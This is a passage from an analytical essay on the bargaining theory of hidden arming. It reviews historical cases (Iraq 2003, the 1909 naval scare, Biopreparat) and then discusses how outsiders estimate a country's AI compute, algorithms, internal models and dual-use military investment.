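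Such a comparison would need about 150 independent crises at each cost to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 40% at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers would also need to know the costs and how the states bargained, since cheaper arms make war more likely under some bargaining procedures and less likely under others. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, reported a mistake in the 1999 proof and concluded that correcting it appears to reduce the advantage of large samples in testing such theories.

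A simple correlation between military spending and war also would not settle whether hidden military investment causes war. Spending and war can both rise because relations are worsening for some other reason. In the one-sided model, outside aid that changed the payoffs sometimes increased arming while making war less likely.

In *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, Kenkel and Ramsay (2016) fitted a bargaining model to data to estimate quantities that nobody can observe directly. They specified how states make offers, fight and bear costs, then related quantities such as military strength to observable facts about each country. They estimated these relationships by assuming that states had behaved as the model predicts, so the estimates are only as good as that assumption. Testing the theory of hidden arming would require adding a stage in which states invest secretly, because each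 side's cost of war varies at random in their model.

Gartzke's objection is weaker for wars that are already over. Archives can reveal what a state was hiding, so historians may be able to explain a war that neither that state's rival nor outside observers could have predicted.

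## Historical cases of hidden or suspected arming

American forces seized millions of pages of Iraqi government records in 2003, along with recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. Historians can therefore check theories about the Iraq War against what Iraqi leaders told each other in private.

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and made this a condition for lifting economic sanctions. UN inspectors worked in Iraq until December 1998 and returned in November 2002. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programmes to make them.

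### The case for a rational mistake

In a 2013 blog post, Debs and Monteiro argued that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a mistaken preventive war of the kind their model predicts. The United States mainly wanted to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have made Saddam's government almost impossible to overthrow. After the victory of 1991, war against a non-nuclear Iraq looked likely to do little damage. In the model's terms, the possible loss, G, was large compared with C, the damage from a preventive war.

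In their account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing of the war. American officials began to fear that Iraq would give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, and they lost confidence that their intelligence agencies would detect a programme in time. Inspections could not settle whether Iraq had such a programme, because no inspector could prove that Iraq was hiding nothing.

Debs and Monteiro also compare Iraq with North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme but which the United States did not attack. North Korea's conventional forces could have done enormous damage. A bomb would also have changed less there, because the United States already had few military options against North Korea. The comparison is useful because it includes a case without a war. But it supports only the part of the theory about how much a war would harm the attacker, and almost any theory would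 predict that states prefer to attack weaker opponents.

The theory takes the extent of American fear as given. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that the theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would be so harmful.

### How certain was Washington?

David Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agreed that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed. But he did not think private information was an important obstacle to a settlement, because both governments had deluded themselves. He added in a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva that everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing banned weapons, so they were wrong but not uncertain.

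Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that American officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt in time.

This disagreement matters because the model predicts a specific level of suspicion. In equilibrium, if state B has found no evidence of a hidden programme, it puts the chance that one exists at exactly C/G, the harm to B from a preventive war divided by the harm from the other state's arming. If an Iraqi bomb would have harmed the United States ten times as much as a preventive war, the predicted suspicion is about 10%. A government that expected war to do comparatively little harm and was nearly certain that Iraq was arming would still want to attack, but the model would not explain why it was so suspicious.

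There is good evidence that the belief was strong and slow to change. In a lecture, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) traced it to 1991, when inspectors caught Iraq moving nuclear equipment away from them by truck. That October the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve future options, and less out of fear of exposing its past. Iraq hid less and less over the next few years, but the agency never seriously revisited this judgement. On this point the evidence supports Lake over the model, in which states revise their beliefs whenever they learn something.

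William Spaniel objected that Washington ignored new information. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Iraq had begun to cooperate. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, later described Iraqi officials as "almost frantic" in their efforts to provide documents and witnesses. Spaniel argued that the United States would have started to negotiate if uncertainty had been the problem. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports at the time were still ambiguous. They added that Washington might have attacked even if it had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003, because it feared missing a later one.

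That last argument makes the theory harder to test. If war can break out even after good news from inspectors, then the fact that this one did is weak evidence for or against the theory.

Spaniel also pointed out that inspections can help without proving anything, by making a secret programme more expensive. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, a successful programme would bring A a net gain of 26 (the 36 it gains in power, less the cost of 10). B could pay A that much to stay unarmed, but attacking costs B only 20, so B would rather attack. If inspectors raised the cost of a programme to 18, A's net gain would also be 18, and B would rather pay that than fight. This works only if A can count on B to keep paying.

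### What Iraq was hiding

In 1991 Iraqi scientists advised their government to admit everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, decided to declare only what he thought outsiders already knew. When inspectors began to uncover the rest, Iraq secretly destroyed thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones, without keeping the evidence inspectors would need. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons nobody knew about. Without that evidence, Iraq could never fully prove how much it had once had or that it had destroyed everything.

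*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how continued denial would keep the sanctions on Iraq in place, but each new admission was also likely to prolong them because it showed that Iraq had lied before. When Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large number of documents it had hidden, and sceptical governments treated them as proof that it was always hiding something.

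The Iraqi archives give little support to Lake's view, also found in earlier work on strategic ambiguity, that Saddam deliberately left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran and rebels at home. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no sign of such a strategy in the records. An Iraqi general had described it to American researchers as "deterrence by doubt", but later withdrew the claim, saying that Western news reports had influenced him. Saddam repeatedly told his own officials the truth. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said at a closed meeting in the late 1990s.

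The records contain better explanations for Saddam's secrecy than a wish to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons. Helfont describes research by Gregory Koblentz on the agency that had hidden the weapons in 1991. The agency also protected Saddam against coups, and opening it to inspectors would have exposed it to American intelligence services that were trying to overthrow him. Saddam could still have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without ever discussing it, and he did tell his American interrogator that he feared an Iranian invasion.

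The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* emphasises a different fear, that the United States would punish Iraq whatever it did. In 1997 US secretary of state Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed. The following year Congress made removing Saddam American policy. The chapter also notes that Iraq made its largest admissions when it thought its opponents already knew the facts. Iraq had little reason to volunteer anything else if it expected no reward.

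Some of the confusion was unintentional. Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam's ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate with inspectors, but some still refused. Some scientists hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, sometimes hoping to profit from them. In early 2002 the government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American accusations. Officials objected that this would break treaty obligations, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles, but none objected that it would reveal an active programme.

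Saddam may not even have realised that Washington was in doubt. According to a review in Lawfare, Steve Coll's history *The Achilles Trap* shows that he assumed the CIA knew he had no such weapons. He therefore took American accusations as proof that the United States wanted to remove him regardless.

Iraq thus only partly fits the theory of hidden arming. Its own choices created the uncertainty, but the hidden action was disarmament. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that has not armed loses nothing by letting its rival verify this, whereas Iraq believed it had a great deal to lose.

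Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons programme and hiding it. Israeli intelligence first heard about the secret uranium enrichment in 1989. American bombing destroyed much of the programme during the Gulf War, but that war began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. The United States was surprised after the war by how large the programme had been. Iraq was in much greater danger of a preventive war in 2003, when it no longer had a nuclear programme.

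### Were the weapons the reason for the war?

Lake also objected that the Bush administration did not seriously estimate the cost of governing Iraq after the war. A realistic value of C might have exceeded G, in which case the model predicts peace. Debs and Monteiro granted that the administration had biases, but a theory of rational choice cannot explain why the administration ignored such a large cost. An article in Washington Monthly added that the theory explains an attack better than it explains a plan to occupy and democratise the country.

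*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides scholars into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration went to war mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while the other sees those fears as a pretext for extending American dominance. Historians have seen only a fraction of the American documents, so the two camps often disagree about how to read the same few sources.

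*Sanctions with Inspectors* gives some reasons to think that nothing Iraq revealed in the last months before the war would have prevented it. In March 2002 President Bush reportedly told a group of senators that the United States would remove Saddam. A year later he said privately that American forces would invade even if Saddam left the country. Doubt about Iraq's weapons may still have helped persuade Bush to invade in the first place, and it led many in Washington to support the war. But if Bush had already decided, better information in early 2003 would probably not have prevented the war.

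### The naval scare of 1909

Britain faced a similar problem before the First World War but responded differently. Germany's navy law of 1908 provided for four dreadnoughts a year, large modern warships named after the British battleship that had made older ones obsolete. That autumn the German navy promised contracts for the next year's ships to two shipyards before the German parliament had approved the money. British officials also heard that Germany was stockpiling materials and that the arms maker Krupp was expanding its production of naval guns. One of the people who warned them ran a British company that made naval guns, and so stood to profit if Britain built more warships.

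Anyone could count hulls in a shipyard, but guns, turrets and armour took a long time to make, and factories could produce them out of sight. If Germany had stockpiled them, it might finish its ships much faster than the published schedule suggested. Britain therefore knew that the programme existed but was unsure of its pace. Bas and Coe model a similar doubt.

In March 1909 the British government told parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Germany replied that it would have only 13 by the end of 1912. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed that naval attachés from each country inspect the other's shipyards, but the two governments never reached an agreement. Germany turned out to have nine dreadnoughts at the end of March 1912 and 13 by December, as it had said. But the British had no good reason to accept the German figure in 1909, because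 Germany would have given the same figure if it had been secretly building faster.

Britain responded by building more ships. The government had planned to order four dreadnoughts and add four more if necessary, and in July 1909 it decided to build all eight. Britain had larger yards and more money than Germany, and a big warship took two years or more to complete, so there was time to catch up if the suspicions were correct. The head of the navy, Admiral John Fisher, had earlier suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour, but the king thought the idea mad. An attack would have started a war with a great power, when Britain could afford to build enough ships to meet the danger.

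Debs and Monteiro's model does not allow the suspicious state, B, to match a suspected build-up, since B can only attack or make an offer. When a state can match the build-up in time, its uncertainty may lead to wasteful arming instead of war. The United States reacted in much the same way to the supposed Soviet lead in missiles in the late 1950s.

The extra ships added to the naval race, which made Britain and Germany more hostile to each other. But doubt about German shipbuilding did not cause the war of 1914. That war grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, and by then Britain had a clear lead in dreadnoughts.

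### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. In 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, which developed such weapons under the cover of civilian research. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people in dozens of institutes and factories. Some of these sites made real vaccines and medicines, and much of the equipment could serve both civilian and military purposes.

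Western governments had some grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk after leaking from a military plant separate from Biopreparat. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but did not know how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

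American and British leaders then pressed the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, mostly in private. Their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after the staff had removed much of the evidence. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

For most of Biopreparat's existence, the Soviet Union's rivals suspected something but greatly underestimated the program. This fits the models poorly. In them, a state does not need a defector to become suspicious, so a ban without inspections should have made the United States very suspicious from the start.

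Even if the United States had known the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons program, it would have had little reason to attack. Each side could already destroy the other with nuclear weapons, so a preventive war would have been catastrophic, and biological weapons would have changed the balance of power only slightly. No major dispute between the two countries depended on the strength of the Soviet biological arsenal.

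The United States gave up its biological weapons after 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe it had. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he had expected to find a secret American programme until he toured the American sites in December 1991. As with Iraq, true statements about disarmament did not convince a suspicious rival, and in this case the disbelief led to more secret arming by the Soviet Union.

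### Choosing cases and reading intentions

Iraq attracts so much attention partly because a war happened. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period example, war breaks out 64% of the time. In another 20% of cases, state A secretly arms and state B neither finds the programme nor attacks. In the remaining 16%, A has no programme and B does not attack. When B finds nothing, it attacks 44% of the time, and it is no more suspicious when it attacks than when it doesn't. A researcher who studied only the wars would see an attack follow suspicion every time, and would greatly overestimate how dangerous suspicion is.

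A fairer test would take every programme that a rival suspected, including North Korea's and the German shipbuilding of 1909, and count how many led to war. Even that list would leave out programmes that nobody suspected. If Pasechnik and other insiders had kept quiet, historians might still know very little about Biopreparat.

Historians find it even harder to show that a state kept its rival guessing on purpose. Germany said it had placed its contracts early to get better prices from shipbuilders. The Soviet Union had a treaty violation to conceal, which would have been reason enough for secrecy without any thought of bargaining. To establish the motive, historians would need records of leaders discussing what a rival should be left to believe. In the Iraqi recordings, Saddam and his advisers do discuss what to reveal to the inspectors, but they were mostly trying to work out how to get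 the sanctions lifted.

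## What outsiders can observe of a country's AI effort

Like German shipbuilding in 1909, a country's AI effort is partly visible and partly hidden. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, while a better training method may fit in a few files. Most published estimates concern the United States and China. Companies do much of the work in both, so outsiders study what those companies build, buy and publish. (Whether commercial capacity is also military capacity is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

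### Chips and data centres

The processing capacity used to train and run AI models, known as compute, comes from specialised chips. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

The research group Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts estimate a site's compute, starting from a photograph. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. The analysts count the units and their fans, work out how much heat these can remove, and from that estimate how much power the computers inside can use. They infer the type of chip from who owns the site, when it opened and which chips were on sale a few months earlier.

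In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. One of its three zones has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Coloured streaks on some of the fans showed that they were turning, which helped establish that three of the four buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts those three at 170 megawatts after also allowing for empty server racks, since only about 76% of the racks in the district are reportedly occupied. Cottier and Bye estimate the three buildings' compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus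 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee.

Outsiders can usually estimate a data center's power capacity fairly well. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its figure for cooling capacity at a Google site in Nebraska almost exactly matched a permit. But its analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic use first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946, but errors within a factor of 1.4 could easily reverse that order.

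Outsiders can see an AI building under construction long before it starts running. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Outsiders are slower to learn that a building has started running. An image from May 2026 showed one of the buildings almost finished, and an image from 18 August showed it running, but Epoch AI did not publish its estimate until 6 November.

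The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images could help verify future agreements on AI. They could show that a country was not building new sites, but they are much less useful for checking how it uses the sites it has, because a building used to train a new model can look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is renting a data centre, or how much of it.

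### A country's total compute

Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, and even that share is uncertain (30% to 79%). Outsiders who want a national total have to count chips in some other way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese organisations get them:

| Source of chips | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
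| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's legal chip purchases are fairly easy to count from sellers' public accounts, but smuggling is much harder to measure. News of a single alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised ChinaTalk's estimate of the number smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. None of the four big American cloud companies would disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

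The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, but all four estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates China's compute from the work its chips do, such as running chatbots, ranking videos and training models. This estimate is also 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two authors did not compare figures until both had finished. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total depends on an assumption that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The work itself would need only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming 30% would give a total of 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million. The author was least sure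 of a category that includes surveillance and military work, which leaves almost no public trace.

Analysts also disagree about what to count. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. Chips that China rents abroad could explain a difference of this size between the estimates. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has access to everything that China does not, its advantage is about six to one when the rented chips count as Chinese and ten to one when they don't. The distinction would matter in a crisis because foreign governments might be able to cut off China's access to the rented chips.

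These totals also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a six-month-old sales figure is more than a third too low. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of these chips, is on course to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). China therefore still has good reason to seek foreign chips, including those that outsiders find hardest to count.

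### Spending

Large American companies report their investment every quarter. Quartz reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which had this figure by early June, puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share. These are probably the most exact and timely numbers outsiders have about any part of a national AI effort.

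When a site's owner does not publish its costs, as at Horinger, Epoch AI estimates them by multiplying the site's estimated power by a standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt. This gives $6.4 billion for Horinger's three working buildings. Because the cost estimate is calculated from the power estimate, it cannot confirm that estimate independently. It may also be less accurate than the power estimate, because Epoch AI uses the same price for all chips and locations, although real costs vary a great deal.

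Even an exact budget would not show how a company divides its chips between research and paying customers. Two countries could spend the same amount while one used most of its compute to develop better models and the other used most of its compute to serve the models it already had. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things that the company has begun to report: how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

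### Skilled people

Outsiders can trace researchers through their papers, degrees and public job histories. These records reveal more about where people work than what they work on, and someone who moves to a secret project may stop publishing. Skill also has no standard unit, such as the H100 chip for computing power, so even an analyst with a complete list of names would have to guess how much each person contributed.

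Outsiders can more easily see which way people move. Wang writes that American companies attract many talented engineers, including Chinese ones, with higher salaries, more compute and the chance to work with other good researchers. These engineers take some of what they know with them, which makes it harder for either country to keep a method secret for long.

Counting people also becomes less useful as AI does more of the research. Parrack argues that more compute increasingly means more AI systems doing research and working on more experiments at once. A country's research workforce would then depend partly on its chips and partly on how good its internal models are. Outsiders can estimate its supply of chips, but they mostly cannot estimate the quality of its internal models.

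### Algorithms

A better training method produces a more capable model from the same chips. Satellites can't photograph a training method, so outsiders have to infer improvements by comparing a model's capability with the amount of computation used to train it. Companies often keep that amount secret, and outsiders may have no reliable figure for the newest models.

Suppose outsiders know that a country has 10 units of compute, but not how efficiently it uses them. Its methods may be no better than the published ones (an efficiency of 1) or up to three times as good, so its effective capacity, compute times efficiency, is between 10 and 30. A rival with an effective capacity of 20 cannot tell whether it is ahead. If every efficiency in the range is equally likely, the chance that it is ahead is one half. Better satellites would not help, because the rival already knows how much compute the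 country has. If the compute estimate is also uncertain by a factor of 1.4, the country's effective capacity may be anywhere from about 7 to 42.

This resembles the model by Meirowitz and colleagues in which a rival sees a research budget but not whether the research has worked.

Hidden improvements of this kind have mattered in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models predicted text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that time must have come almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Pretraining then improved sharply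 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Outsiders could already use all these models, but the chart gave them a much better idea of where the gains had come from. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test the models on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the method of measurement produced the shape of the curve.

### How outsiders misjudged DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost only $5.6 million. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors wondered whether companies would need so many chips. Many observers had expected American limits on chip exports to keep Chinese models further behind, and now had to consider that Chinese methods were much better than they had thought.

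The low figure of $5.6 million then came under scrutiny too. It corresponds to 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and covers the final training run, but not the earlier research and failed experiments. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis raises the hours by half in its own calculations, on the grounds that Chinese companies gain from appearing to need few chips while the United States is restricting exports. In September 2026 three American security agencies called the figure misleading, saying it left out the true cost of data copied from American models. DeepSeek's resources are still in dispute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines what the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said about them in a leaked transcript.

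The disclosed run also needed little computing power compared with the sites satellites can pick out. About 2,000 chips drawing a few megawatts could have finished it in eight weeks, while Epoch AI generally tracks sites planned for at least 100 megawatts. Horinger, at its estimated capacity, could have done it in a day and a half. Outsiders with good estimates of a country's largest data centres can therefore miss the work that most changes its position.

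### What released models reveal

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can measure its ability directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. This margin of error is small compared with those for estimates of compute. Predicting the next model's ability is harder. The best score has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, so extending the old trend would have predicted only a little more than half of the improvement.

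Outsiders learn even more if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. They can then run the model on their own computers, test it without the company's knowledge and see how much compute it needs. Chinese companies have published the weights of many strong models, while the leading American companies keep those of their best models private. American analysts have therefore been able to examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese analysts could examine American ones. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects this to change because China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

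Wang estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. This kind of comparison depends heavily on what each side has released, and a company may be capable of more than its releases show.

### Models that stay inside the company

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. A model of the same class was released to the public two months later. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The model's existence was public, but a government could have kept such a model secret. Outsiders would then have underestimated that country's hacking ability by about seven months, which is roughly the whole lead that Wang gives the United States over China.

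OpenAI has published results from models that outsiders cannot use. In May 2026 one of its internal models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In December an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Such results are far more convincing than a company's description of its own model, because mathematicians can check the proof and a much weaker model could not have found it. But a proof does not show how many attempts the model needed, what they cost or how good the model is at anything else. Mowshowitz notes that the chart in Pachocki's article includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2.

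### What companies choose to disclose

Pachocki published the chart to encourage AI companies to adopt common limits. Each would agree not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He acknowledged that the data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the same kind of curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He wrote that companies rarely share this information.

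The curves show pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A summary of Kaplan's article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples of how much this can hide:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on an index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
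| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss without being the most capable. Each company also measures loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies are improving but cannot tell which is ahead. Kaplan also warns that a company could change its loss figure by altering how it trains or tests a model. Loss curves are useful evidence about one part of training but would be weak evidence that a company or country was holding back.

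AI companies also have reason to be selective about what they reveal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can tell roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

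Even people with access to the hidden evidence were unsure how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A rival that stole every document might therefore still not know.

Outside review can at least show when a disclosure proves less than it appears to. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small survey of how people used the model. Anthropic now plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Fudenberg and Koh thought this kind of arrangement could shorten the time before a rival discovers secret progress, although a foreign government would also have to believe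 the evaluators.

### Copying and theft

A country can also gain ability without developing it. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper.

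China rejected the accusations (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Both governments have an interest in whether Chinese models owe most of their ability to copying. If they do, they are weaker evidence that export controls have failed or that Chinese methods are as good as American ones.

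Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, makes it harder to infer a country's compute and methods from the models it releases. Suppose a country seems to have 10 units of compute but releases a model that would normally take 30. Its methods may be three times as good as outsiders thought, or it may have 20 more units that they failed to count. Or it may have ordinary methods and no hidden chips, and have made up the difference by distilling a rival's model. The released model could look much the same in each case, but a country that relied on copying would have trouble overtaking its rival, and would fall behind if the rival stopped releasing its best models.

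Copying can happen quickly. The agencies say that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been on general release for only about three months when they published their advisory. A company that releases a strong model therefore shows rivals how good the model is and helps them catch up. Keeping the model internal prevents this kind of copying but leaves outsiders more uncertain about its capabilities.

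Stealing a model's weights would give a country the model at once, without the cost of training it. Unlike building a data centre, the theft could leave nothing for outsiders to see, because the country's spending, chips and published research would look the same as before. The victim might not notice the theft either. The country would still need chips to run the model, so an estimate of its compute would give some idea of how widely it could use the model.

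## Commercial AI investment with military uses

Even if outsiders could count every chip in a country, they would not know what the chips were for. The same data centre can run a chatbot for customers one day and search satellite images for targets the next. A rival therefore has to estimate how much of the country's AI effort is military.

### Why some technologies resist arms control

Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology determine how much this hinders arms control.

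The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

The second feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn the weak points of many military drones, as well as commercial secrets. An agreement has to let each side detect cheating without giving away too much else:

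| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

Nuclear inspections also show how openness can reassure a rival. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

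How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

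Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong to the worst group. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside and differ only in its code, if at all. Showing that code to inspectors could expose many other military and commercial systems.

This is a forecast, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. The worst group contains only five cases. One of them, biotechnology, did lead to a treaty, though without a way to verify it. For another, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement. The evidence supports pessimism about AI arms control more than it supports their view that the obstacles are insurmountable.

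AI therefore fits the model by Jelnov and colleagues, in which even some unarmed states refuse inspectors, better than it fits Debs and Monteiro's.

### Counting China's military AI

The Chinese military publishes some of its contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) identified 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. If the other contracts were of similar size, the total would be about $730 million over two years, compared with a Chinese military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

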